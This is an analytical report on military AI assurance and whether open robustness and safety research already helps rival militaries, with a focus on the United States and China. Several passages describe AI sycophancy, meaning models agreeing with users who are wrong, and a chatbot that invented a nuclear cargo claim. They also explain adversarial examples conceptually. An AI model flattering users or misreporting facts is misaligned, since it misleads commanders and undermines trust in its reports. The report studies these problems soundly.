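# Open AI Robustness and Safety Research and What It Already Gives Rival Militaries

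## What military AI assurance is and how knowledge of it becomes public

Military AI assurance is the evidence and argument that an AI system will behave as intended in the conditions where an armed force uses it. Most of the methods behind that evidence come from civilian research that universities and companies publish, and defence ministries also publish a good deal of their own guidance. Rival armed forces can read all of this. De facto sharing occurs when knowledge reaches a rival because it is public, without any government deciding to give it to that rival. In deliberate sharing, a government chooses to give safety or assurance knowledge to a rival government. Whether deliberate sharing adds anything to what is already published is disputed, above all in the case of the United States and China, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as knowledge and what counts as having it.

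### A drone that looks for tanks

A drone might carry a camera and a machine-learning model that picks out tanks in the video. Its developers trained the model on pictures from clear summer days, and it finds, say, 95 of every 100 tanks in new pictures of the same sort. A commander can conclude very little from that figure about how the model will perform in snow or smoke, with a scratched lens, or against a tank whose crew has painted its turret with a pattern chosen to fool it.

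Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen by an opponent. If the drone still finds 90 tanks in snow but only 30 with painted turrets, it is fairly robust to snow but not to paint, so the term means little unless the condition is specified. Researchers call the painted turret an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU states develop military equipment together, defines robustness as keeping up the intended performance "under any circumstances", a standard that no real system meets. It suggests more practical ways to measure robustness, which are to count errors and deviations, introduce errors on purpose and simulate attacks.

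Test and evaluation is the set of trials a military uses to decide whether a system works and is safe enough to field. Testers might fly a drone over a range that holds tanks, decoys and school buses, and compare its results with a threshold they fixed beforehand. That threshold depends on the mission and can't be determined by examining the model. Testers can accept more mistakes from a drone that only alerts a human analyst than from one that steers a warhead. In UK defence, according to the guidance card *Principles into Practice*, teams judge reliability against mission-critical requirements, where failure could kill people or break international law.

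Trials also cannot cover every condition a system may meet. Ten kinds each of weather, terrain, vehicle, viewing angle and camera damage already make 100,000 combinations, more than any test range will fly. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Department of Defense's testing office, says that comprehensive testing has become hard for many AI components and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging.

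Somebody therefore has to argue from the few hundred trial flights to how the system would perform in a war, and assurance is this argument together with its evidence. It will draw on the trial results, records of what the training pictures contained, limits on use (no flights in snow), and a human check before anyone fires. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introduction from the British defence laboratory Dstl, points out that people would not let even a trustworthy system do just anything without supervision. A model can therefore have good assurance without being robust in all conditions. If it fails in snow, for example, its assurance can still be good if orders ground the drone in winter and the summer evidence is strong. A model that nobody has tested has no assurance, even if it would in fact cope with anything.

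### Six kinds of knowledge, and how each gets out

An engineer who wants to build such an argument needs several different things, and they do not travel equally well.

| Kind of knowledge | In the drone's case | Usual public route |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | The idea that a model can score well on test pictures and still miss a painted turret | Papers, talks, newspapers |
| Methods | A procedure for designing such patterns and measuring how far the find rate falls | Papers and conferences |
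| Software tools | Code that runs the procedure on any image model | Code repositories, often alongside open-weight models |
| Process guidance | Rules on who tests what, when, against which threshold, and who signs | Manuals, standards, regulators' guidance |
| Test data | Footage of real tanks in snow, with a record of every miss | Mostly civilian datasets; military footage seldom |
| Practical skill | A tester's sense of which failures matter and which results look too good | Hardly any; it moves with people |

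Specialists call most of the practical skill tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and contact and cannot fully write down.

Papers and conferences are the oldest and widest channel. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, let readers practise as well as read. Closed models can also help a rival. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence purposes. Standards bodies are another channel. For example, the European Defence Agency took its definition of robustness from a civilian international standard on AI terminology that any country's engineers can consult. Regulators, particularly in civil aviation, publish what evidence they expect before they certify a system.

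Perhaps more surprisingly, the armed forces publish a lot about AI testing themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the department cleared for public release, sets out responsibilities and procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals lay down what testing programmes must do, while guidebooks give practitioners the detail on how to do it. Some of this detailed guidance is public too. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is marked for unlimited distribution, and in September of that year the Department of Defense (2025) completed a further guidebook on autonomous systems, which is also openly posted.

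Britain sets a different limit on what it publishes. Anyone can download the first part of the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which contains the directive. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not currently available to the general public. *Supporting Resources*, a page for British project teams, directs readers who want the toolkit to their contact in the ministry. How much process guidance a rival can read therefore depends on which country wrote it.

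### Available, noticed, understood, used

On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), ran an article on the dangers of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Liu described it in the South China Morning Post the next day, in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The PLA Daily article called the tendency a "severe threat" and said it does far more harm in war than in daily life. A commander who already favours a plan gets an assessment that favours it too, alternatives are overlooked, and miscalculation becomes more likely. Liu lists command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as the uses that the article was concerned about.

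The concept of sycophancy comes from civilian safety research. Companies train AI assistants on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant can score well by agreeing even when they are wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

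The PLA Daily article does not prove that the Chinese military has absorbed this research. For that to happen, the research must be available to the military, someone there must notice it, someone must understand it, and it must change what the military does. Each step can fail even when the one before it has succeeded.

Relevant research was already public when PLA Daily took up sycophantic military AI. Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, and *Digital Yes-Men* (Kwik, 2025), an openly available paper on the subject, appeared in a policy journal a year before PLA Daily's coverage.

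The June article also shows that somebody who writes for the Chinese military has noticed the concept, but not where that person found it, because Liu mentions no study as the source. Li (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, had explained the idea to general readers at the University of Hong Kong five weeks earlier, and by then it was common enough that an author could have picked it up almost anywhere. By contrast, *当AI“善解人意”，请多一分清醒* (2026), a column in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, attributes its warning about "warm" chatbots to a study by Oxford researchers in *Nature*. A Chinese online library of reports lists the US Department of Defense's guidebook on testing under a Chinese title, so somebody in China has noticed it, but the listing is not evidence that an officer has opened it.

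The PLA Daily author blamed sycophancy on "algorithmic training mechanisms and human feedback loops", a compressed form of the explanation that Sharma and colleagues support. This shows a real grasp of the concept, but writing the article did not require the ability to measure sycophancy in a particular command-post assistant. To measure it, a tester might put the same intelligence question to the assistant twice, once from an officer who says the bridge is intact and once from an officer who says it is down, and count how often the answer follows the officer.

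Kwik proposes two main remedies for sycophancy, changing the model (through fine-tuning, for instance) and training its users, and regards the second as necessary because designers can never remove the problem completely. *Digital yes-men*, a summary from the Asser Institute, the research centre in The Hague where Kwik works, explains that developers can penalise a model for agreeing when the user is wrong, and that officers can learn to avoid phrasings that invite agreement. Signs that the PLA had adopted any of this would include a retrained model, a course for staff officers, or a sycophancy test among the conditions for accepting a new system. Liu reports none of these. Liu's article called for action, which if anything suggests that Liu did not think enough had been done yet.

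PLA Daily does sometimes report changes in practice. 何 and 陈 (2026), in *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口*, describe a soldier in a People's Armed Police unit in Guangxi who nearly typed his unit's fitness standards into a public chatbot. The unit then gave its troops a card listing ten things to think about before using AI and ten to check before entering anything. The story is about secrecy rather than sycophancy, and it should be treated with caution because it is a moral tale in an official newspaper. But it describes a specific unit, a document and a change in what the troops do, while the June article, as Liu describes it, includes none of these.

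There are other reasons not to make much of one article. Scholars write some of these pieces. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* identifies the two authors of an earlier essay as academics at China's National Defense University, which is influential but doesn't issue orders to brigades. PLA Daily also publishes many such articles. For an analysis in War on the Rocks in August 2026, Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and counted roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control, or about eighteen a day. Lim thinks the leadership turned to AI because it distrusts human commanders. If that is right, the newspaper may print warnings about over-trusting machines even while the leadership's policy is to trust them more.

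The discussion has continued since June, still at the level of concepts. In November, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argued that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. In December, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026) argued that algorithms cannot replace human judgement.

These problems are not peculiar to China. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) drew on published research to raise a similar worry about weakened human judgement while the Pentagon was hurrying to deploy language models. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relays a CNN investigation into an incident that same spring. According to CNN, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine open sources with secret intercepts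 about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting ready before a closer review caught the mistake. The error was an invented fact rather than flattery, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a government system, so the testing manuals may never have applied to it. Still, American forces had access to every open paper on unreliable chatbots, in their own language, and the knowledge did not reach the analyst in time. There is little reason to assume that it reaches Chinese analysts more easily.

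### Redundant, safer, more significant

The Chinese analysts whom Feng quotes saw the episode as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. If the two governments agreed, their deliberate sharing could take any of three forms, given what is already public.

It is *redundant* if the rival could do just as much without it. It is *safer* if it reveals little that is new, and far less than it would if the whole field were secret. It is *more significant* if it changes the rival's understanding or practice in a way that reading published work alone would not.

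An act of sharing can't be both redundant and more significant, but it can be both safer and more significant. The four steps don't always occur together, so a military can use less than is available to it, perhaps much less. Help that stays entirely within the published material reveals little, but it can still increase how much of that material the rival can use.

The drone example includes a case of each. Sending Beijing a copy of the February 2025 guidebook would be redundant, because the Chinese report library already has one. If American testers spent two weeks working through the guidebook with Chinese testers, using footage of ordinary lorries, they would need to disclose almost nothing about American weapons, and the Chinese testers might learn to run trials they could previously only read about. This would be both safer and more significant. Handing over the records of where the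 American drone missed tanks in snow would also be significant, but not at all safe.

A brief message can also combine the two. Suppose one government tells the other that it never lets a chatbot's report trigger a boarding until a person has checked the original sources. That single sentence is new information, reveals nothing about any weapon, and might matter a great deal if a ship is in the wrong place.

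"Safer" in this sense refers only to disclosure, and a country can lose by sharing in other ways. Better trials make a Chinese drone less likely to hit a school bus but also more likely to hit an American tank. Because the two weeks with the lorries were significant, they could make the rival's weapons work better even if they revealed no secrets.

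## The case that open publication is enough

In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for a US–Chinese dialogue on "superintelligence" in Shenzhen. The two sides planned to share testing methods and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue is about advanced AI in general, not weapons. A sceptic could object that the methods for testing AI are mostly public already, so the two governments have little to share.

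Applied to military AI and written out in full, the sceptic's argument goes like this:

1. The methods that matter for testing and hardening military AI are already public.
2. A rival with good scientists can use them without help.
3. Publishing speeds up the publisher's own progress and exposes its mistakes.
4. Restricting publication would therefore cost the publisher more than it would deny the rival.
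5. A special government channel would add little to what the rival can already read, and would bring political risk.

The argument concludes both that openness does little harm and that it makes deliberate sharing redundant. These claims are easily confused because both sound favorable to openness, but they need different evidence, and the evidence that openness does little harm is much stronger.

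The premises have considerable support. The Pentagon's testing guidebooks, the research on sycophancy and much of the code for fooling image models can be downloaded. Researchers also work together without waiting for their governments. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and that China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner since 2017. Most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author, so this channel is narrower than those rankings suggest, but it is far wider than the official one. By early 2025 the two governments had held only one dedicated dialogue on AI, in Geneva, and reached an agreement that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

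Few people dispute that Chinese scientists can use the research they read. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that leans against technical cooperation, grants that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets sooner or later. Researchers who can make these discoveries on their own can presumably follow published results.

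A government channel also carries political risks that posting a manual on a website does not. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports a dialogue but warns against letting Chinese officials use it to offer more work on safety in return for looser American controls on chip exports. Bucknall and colleagues add that states and companies tend to bend international standard-setting towards their own interests, and that a partner could hide a backdoor in jointly built tools.

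### What the Corson panel found

The best-known evidence on harm comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s American officials feared that Soviet weapons designers were relying on Western research, and an intelligence agency had already clashed with academics over cryptography papers. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies panel led by the physicist Dale Corson examined how much open science had helped the Soviets. Intelligence officials gave the whole panel secret-level briefings, and six members with higher clearances saw more highly classified material.

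The panel divided technology transfer into four steps: an adversary tries to get the information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology, and becomes militarily stronger as a result. The panel had ample evidence of Soviet attempts and some well-documented losses, but its information on absorption was incomplete, and its information on military effects was largely fragmentary.

Its figures came from the CIA's deputy director. In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, Inman (1982) told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had made about 70 per cent of the acquisitions of militarily useful Western technology. Most of the remaining 20 to 30 per cent came through legal purchases, open publications and other Soviet organisations, such as the trade ministry. Only "a small percentage" came from direct technical exchanges by scientists and students.

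These figures do not show how much the Soviet Union gained from reading open publications, because nobody had worked out a separate share for them. The small percentage covers personal contact. Publications are counted in the same 20 to 30 per cent, along with purchases, and some are also in the 70 per cent, because the intelligence services collected openly as well as secretly. Inman listed unclassified government reports and open technical documents among their sources, and said the Soviets collected public material in bulk to target their spying better.

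According to a 1982 newspaper report by Hilts, Admiral Inman told two House subcommittees that scientific papers were only a very small part of the problem, but warned that restrictions might follow within 18 months unless scientists voluntarily held some back. His remark about papers carries some weight because he was pressing scientists to publish less and had no obvious reason to play the problem down.

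The panel's firmer finding came from individual cases, among which it saw no documented example of a significant loss that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The incidents it did see mostly involved Eastern bloc visitors who strayed from their agreed field of study, evaded travel restrictions or spent suspiciously long in the library. The panel could not connect any of these incidents with an improvement in a Soviet weapon. The six cleared members found some of the suspicions unconvincing, remarking that by such standards most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982, *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel*).

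The strength of this evidence depends on how hard anyone had looked. The committee that tracked technology losses had received that task only in late 1981, and Deutch and colleagues conceded that the intelligence agencies had concentrated on the bigger channels. The panel said its negative finding could be interpreted in different ways. The finding is decent evidence that little was lost through open science compared with espionage and illegal trade, but weaker evidence that the loss was small in absolute terms.

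### Security by accomplishment

The panel argued for "security by accomplishment" over security through secrecy. It held that a country stays safe mainly by discovering and building things faster than its adversaries, which it does best when its scientists can read and criticise one another's work. This argument did not depend on the leak being small. The panel's main example was the transistor. In the early 1950s, free circulation of information about transistors gave the American electronics and computer industries an enormous boost, and the armed forces benefited too. The panel also argued that controls would drive good researchers and students away from the fields that mattered most to defence.

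The part of this argument that best fits AI robustness is that publication exposes errors. Suppose a laboratory trains the tank-finding drone's model to resist painted turrets and tests it only against patterns the laboratory designed. If it publishes the work, outside researchers will try patterns it never thought of, and a bad defence will fail in a university test before it can fail in battle. A laboratory that works in secret has to find all its critics internally, and they are likely to overlook the same flaws it does.

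The panel also thinks secrecy achieves less than it seems to. Others eventually make the same discoveries, and often the most useful thing to know about a technology is that it works. Using the atomic bomb would have revealed its basic character even if there had been no spies.

According to the National Academies panel, new findings would inevitably reach adversaries, but the risk was acceptable because American industry and the American military could turn science into technology faster. The argument therefore depends on which side can use published research sooner. Publishing a method is worthwhile if it advances the publisher by a year and the rival by a month, but may not be if the rival fields the method first. The panel admitted in a footnote that the Soviet Union might partly catch up because it redesigned its weapons more often, a possibility the panel had not been able to investigate.

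Nor did the panel want everything open. Countries should keep secret those properties of actual weapons that would help an enemy design countermeasures. The drone's record of missed tanks would qualify. For university research, the panel would allow restrictions only if a technology met four conditions:

- it is developing rapidly, with a short path from basic science to use;
- it has direct military applications, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
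- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

AI robustness research easily meets the condition on speed and arguably the one on military use. Whether it confers a significant near-term advantage is contested. It fails the last condition because researchers in many countries, including China, publish the same kind of work. Since the panel would restrict only research that met every condition, its rule would leave most of this work unrestricted. A 1985 presidential directive later treated fundamental research in much the same way.

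The comparison with 1982 makes the case for openness look stronger than it is in one respect. The National Academies panel worried most about know-how, such as the step-by-step instructions for manufacturing a chip, and thought that papers rarely conveyed it. Machine-learning researchers often publish their code, which conveys much of the know-how. The panel also recorded its opponents' point that scientists at the frontier were already closer to military applications than they may have intended. That applies more to someone who publishes working code for hiding vehicles from cameras than it did to most physicists in 1982.

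### Why little harm does not mean nothing to add

The Corson panel examined what was leaking and the drawbacks of controls. Its report supports the claim about harm but does not address the claim about redundancy, because the panel did not consider whether the American government should teach Soviet officials anything.

The panel's reasons for calm weaken the case that open publication is enough. It thought that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and that secrecy kept them apart from the researchers who best understood Western papers. Deutch and colleagues estimated that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union sifted and circulated unclassified Western material, but doubted that this was an effective way to move technology into weapons. A rival like that might gain more from two weeks with American testers than from another 10,000 papers. The panel took a similar view of know-how,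 which is why some of the restrictions it was prepared to accept applied to foreign researchers' participation in sensitive projects.

But if the rival absorbs everything it reads, deliberately sharing the same material is redundant, and openness is giving the rival a great deal. Anyone who claims both that sharing is redundant and that openness is harmless needs a further premise. One possibility is that the publisher stays ahead anyway, which is security by accomplishment. Another is that a rival's better assurance does the publisher no harm, which is doubtful if that assurance also helps the rival's drones find tanks.

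It is hard to find anyone who argues at length that open publication is enough. The case is best treated as one assembled from points others have made, rather than as the position of an identifiable camp. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) comes nearest, observing that openness already produces a great deal of "implicit collaboration" on AI, but it goes on to recommend more active collaboration, including joint work on safety. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would reach the same results anyway, but worries that even a few months' lead could matter. That worry applies to new technical insights, though, not to handing over something already in print.

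The sceptic can also draw on Bucknall and colleagues, who rate shared protocols as one of the safer areas for cooperation because a protocol mostly codifies what both sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that such an exercise will therefore achieve nothing new, but the sceptic can. That conclusion goes too far, because two governments that agree on what counts as an "AI incident" can understand each other's reports, even if neither has learned any computer science from the exercise.

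A narrower version of the argument is stronger. It says that giving a rival published methods is redundant when the rival can already use them. This would be a fair objection to the Shenzhen plan if the exchange of testing methods only involved officials swapping public documents. It doesn't apply to the alert channel, because a government that needs to know about an accident the same night cannot wait for a paper to be published. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced plans for such a channel before the September summit in Washington, which ended without a formal AI agreement.

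The narrow version also leaves out what governments learn about each other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks would give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Deutch and colleagues on the Corson panel similarly credited American participants in scientific exchanges with significant reporting on Soviet military technology.

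### China's research base and the will to use it

The obvious objection to relying on a report from 1982 is that China is not the Soviet Union. The panel drew on *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982), a study that RAND prepared for it, for its picture of cautious, isolated weapons designers. That picture may have been too reassuring even for the Soviet Union. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites American analysts who described a system in which the defence ministries had to report regularly on their progress in assimilating Western technology. The National Academies panel took it as generally recognised that China had only a limited capacity to move industrial technology into its military. That judgement now looks out of date. China has one of the two strongest AI research communities in the world, its government has made moving civilian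 technology into the armed forces a declared policy, and its military researchers have reportedly used American AI models in defence work.

A defender of openness can reply that China's strength also makes restriction less useful, since a country that produces much of the research itself loses little when foreign journals close to it. The reply is sound, but it changes the argument from "publication does little harm" to "restriction would do little good", which is less reassuring. The objection also supports the redundancy claim, because a China that moves papers quickly into practice has less need of foreign instruction.

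The reply cannot settle the comparison of speeds. RAND and Sheehan both put the United States ahead in technical safety research, though Sheehan thinks the lead is far from guaranteed. A country can lead in research without leading in its use, as the American chatbot that invented a nuclear cargo illustrates.

Another objection is that a rival may have the knowledge but not want to use it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warned that competition could push militaries to cut testing short and field AI systems early. An air force under that pressure might skip the snow trials even if it had every manual. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that nuclear risk depends more on psychology and organisational behaviour than on the technology itself.

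CNAS itself partly answers this by arguing that a weapon has to work as intended to be useful, so a competent military has its own reasons to test. This is convincing for tanks in snow but less so for school buses, because that failure mostly harms the people on the bus and the air force may not care enough to pay for the extra trials.

The sceptic can also answer that if a military lacks the will to test, a government lecture on test methods won't supply it either. This is right as a point about knowledge, and it counts against one of CNAS's suggestions, sharing civilian safety research, to the extent that the research is already public. But contact between governments can also affect the incentive to test. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume that it is sacrificing safety to win the race. A Chinese general who believes that the Americans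 skip their snow trials has a reason to skip his own. A published American manual may not change his mind, because it describes what testers are supposed to do, not whether they did it.

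## The case that open research gives too much away

Many politicians in Washington think the sceptic is wrong about harm. They believe that American research, much of it funded by the Pentagon, is strengthening the Chinese military that the US defence budget is supposed to deter, and that calling the research open does not make it harmless. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sets out this view. The committee accepts that science needs international collaboration but argues that China takes more than it gives. American scientists share their work expecting others to do the same, but the committee says Chinese institutions work for a state that sets military goals for research, recruits scientists abroad to meet them and restricts foreign access to the country's largest database of academic papers.

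Members of both parties raise this concern. The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, is a Republican. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said at the committee that the PLA must not turn American breakthroughs, including "sensitive AI," into weapons, according to GovCIO's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

The committee's list of sensitive fields includes AI, with no exception for safety research. Someone who shares the committee's worries would see no reason for one, because any drone owner could benefit from a method that helps drones recognise a painted turret.

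### Directive 189 and the export rules

This view conflicts with National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued on 21 September 1985, three years after the Corson panel reported. The directive counts scientific and engineering work as fundamental research, whether basic or applied, if scientists would normally publish the results and circulate them widely. The law firm Mayer Brown quotes the operative parts in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). Under the directive, the results of this research should stay unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government should classify it. The government may not restrict how scientists conduct or report such research if it is unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S.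 Statutes".

When classification is the means of control, scientists know whether their work is restricted, because a project is either secret or open. Under a vaguer rule about "sensitive" work, cautious scientists would withhold results that nobody needed to hide. Officials also have a reason to classify sparingly, because for classified work the government has to clear staff, guard the material and do without criticism from most American scientists.

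The export rules follow the same idea. Under American law, telling a foreign national about a controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" even if the conversation takes place in the United States. The fundamental research exclusion (15 CFR 734.8) removes the results of open research from these controls. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and its results must be of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must intend to publish the technology and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Under those conditions, Mayer Brown explains, the rules generally permit collaboration even with nationals of countries of concern, such as China.

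A university team that invents a new way to paint turrets and plans to publish it can therefore discuss it with a visiting Chinese researcher without a licence. The team loses the exclusion if it lets the Air Force veto parts of the paper on security grounds or agrees to keep the code as a company's trade secret. It may then need a licence, depending on the technology and the visitor's nationality, employer and intended use.

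The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party criticises some defence officials for still wanting to keep research open whenever it is fundamental and neither controlled nor classified, even in fields with clear military uses. At a workshop in May 2025, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell suggested that the government identify research results related to critical technologies, classify them if necessary and potentially control their publication, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). Directive 189 already allows the government to classify results, but controlling the publication of unclassified ones would break with it.

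### Fourteen hundred papers and forty-five laboratories

The committee looked for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged funding or research support from the defence department and involved a Chinese partner. It found about 1,400, connected with more than 300 grants. In more than 700 of the papers, just over half, the partner had links to China's defence research and industry.

This count covers only public papers, so it is hard to tell from it how much China gained. A Chinese engineer could have read the same papers even if every author had been American. Any extra harm from co-authorship must come from what the partners shared but did not publish, such as failed attempts, half-finished code or advice on which results to distrust.

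The committee's case histories come closer to showing absorption. It obtained documents, which it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about a 12-year partnership between an American professor and a Chinese institution. According to these, the partnership led China to new materials and technologies for "cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". This is the kind of evidence that the Corson panel mostly lacked, although officials anywhere may exaggerate the importance of a project they have backed.

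Another case, also from outside AI, concerns a laboratory at Duke University that built a prototype "invisibility cloak" against microwaves in 2006 with Air Force money. A Chinese doctoral student on the project allegedly passed proprietary research to China, and Duke lost the chance to publish some of its own findings first. If the allegation is true, the student took the work before it was public, so restricting publication would not have prevented the leak.

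Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026), in *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, asked a narrower question for the Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI), an American non-profit. They considered only laboratories that the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. They assumed that working with these laboratories poses some of the most critical risks to national security, even if the research is fundamental or has a civilian purpose. They searched the scientific literature from January 2019 to July 2025 for articles that these laboratories had written with American institutions.

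The study found 45 laboratories and nearly 1,800 articles. About a third of the articles involved three laboratories that specialise in materials for military aerospace. US federal funding was acknowledged in 313 articles, and the study puts that funding at $943.5 million or more. Nearly 72 per cent of the money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research outside medicine, rather than from the Pentagon. A sample of the federally funded articles covers subjects such as AI, radar and directed energy.

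The funding total works out to about $3 million per funded article, far more than an article usually costs, so it presumably includes whole grants that also paid for work with no Chinese partner. It may also omit some funding, since Stoff and colleagues could not establish the amounts for some grants and contracts and think the total is too low. The number of articles also depends heavily on the definition of a military partner. Stoff earlier counted about 27,000 articles over nearly the same years by including all Chinese institutions that belong to the military or support defence research.

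Critics on the university side object that a shared byline reveals little about how closely people worked together, or whether they collaborated at all. An author's affiliation may also have changed between the research and its publication. They also object that the study evaluates policies that began with a presidential memorandum in January 2021, but its articles start two years earlier, and many later ones report work done before universities and agencies had put the policies into practice.

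Stoff and colleagues concede much of the first objection. They call co-authorship statistics snapshots that provide little insight into the nature of a partnership, so they add case studies. The objection about dates is more serious. The study's title raises the question of whether the policies are working, but a total for 2019 to 2025 can't show whether joint work fell after 2021. This objection is much weaker against the House committee's count, because all of those papers appeared more than two years after the memorandum. But the two counts are not fully independent, since one of the CRSI authors is also a lead investigator for the committee.

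Stoff and colleagues also blame American institutions for failing to make simple checks, or for ignoring the risks. They admit that most of the laboratories leave the word "defence" out of their English names, which gives at least some American co-authors an excuse.

Together, the studies are good evidence that American scientists kept publishing with Chinese weapons laboratories, but much weaker evidence of what the laboratories gained. They contain very little about AI robustness.

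### How Washington tightened the rules

Congress had already begun to restrict funding for research with some foreign institutions. The Section 1286 list, named after a provision of the defence authorisation act for 2019, identifies foreign institutions whose conduct the defence department considers a threat to research security. The department may not give a university money specifically for fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution, though an assistant secretary can waive the ban for a particular grant if that serves national security. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a chronology by an association of research universities, traces the ban to the act for fiscal year 2025. Section 215 of the act for 2026 continued and extended it.

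The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, went further in a memorandum of 7 January 2026. *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* lists the main steps, including a ban on fundamental research awards to companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies, a shared store of risk reviews, more spot checks and, where practical, automated monitoring. Several of these closely match complaints from the committee, which had called the list of military companies "functionally meaningless" for fundamental research and objected that different parts of the department did not share their risk assessments.

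In March the Department of War (2026) released a new decision matrix, the table its officials use to review proposals for fundamental research. The matrix bars collaboration with anyone on any of thirteen lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list, whereas Section 215 covers one list. It also bars researchers from using equipment that belongs to listed institutions.

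Section 215 falls under Directive 189's exception for statutes, but the wider ban rests largely on the department's own memoranda. A university could argue that this ban restricts the conduct of unclassified research in a way the directive forbids. The department could answer that it is only deciding what to fund, and that scientists remain free to do the same work with other money.

The Department of War updated its Section 1286 list on 23 July 2026, and the list now includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shandong University (*Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*). It has 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). At first it covered mainly military academies and universities close to the defence industry, and it expanded to civilian universities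 only in 2025. Kharon, a research firm, links Shanghai Jiao Tong to work on hypersonic weapons and Fudan to chips whose buyers include the PLA.

Those concerns are serious, but they have little to do with image classifiers. A listing usually covers the whole university, so a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong who studies robustness falls under the same ban as the materials laboratory that works on missile parts. At Tsinghua University, only a centre for security and strategy is listed, and Peking University is not on the list. Unless one of the other twelve lists prevents it, the Pentagon could fund a robustness project with a partner in Beijing and have to refuse the same project with a partner in Shanghai.

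In August the department gave 30 American universities, including Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, two weeks to review their foreign partnerships and end the problematic ones, or risk losing funding. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected in ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026) that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said most of the council's members had moved away from such partnerships years before, and she worried that the government would hold universities liable for ties that predated the list.

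*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported that all 30 universities had satisfied the department by October. The reviews led to more than 80 termination-related actions, including some precautionary ones involving institutions not on the list.

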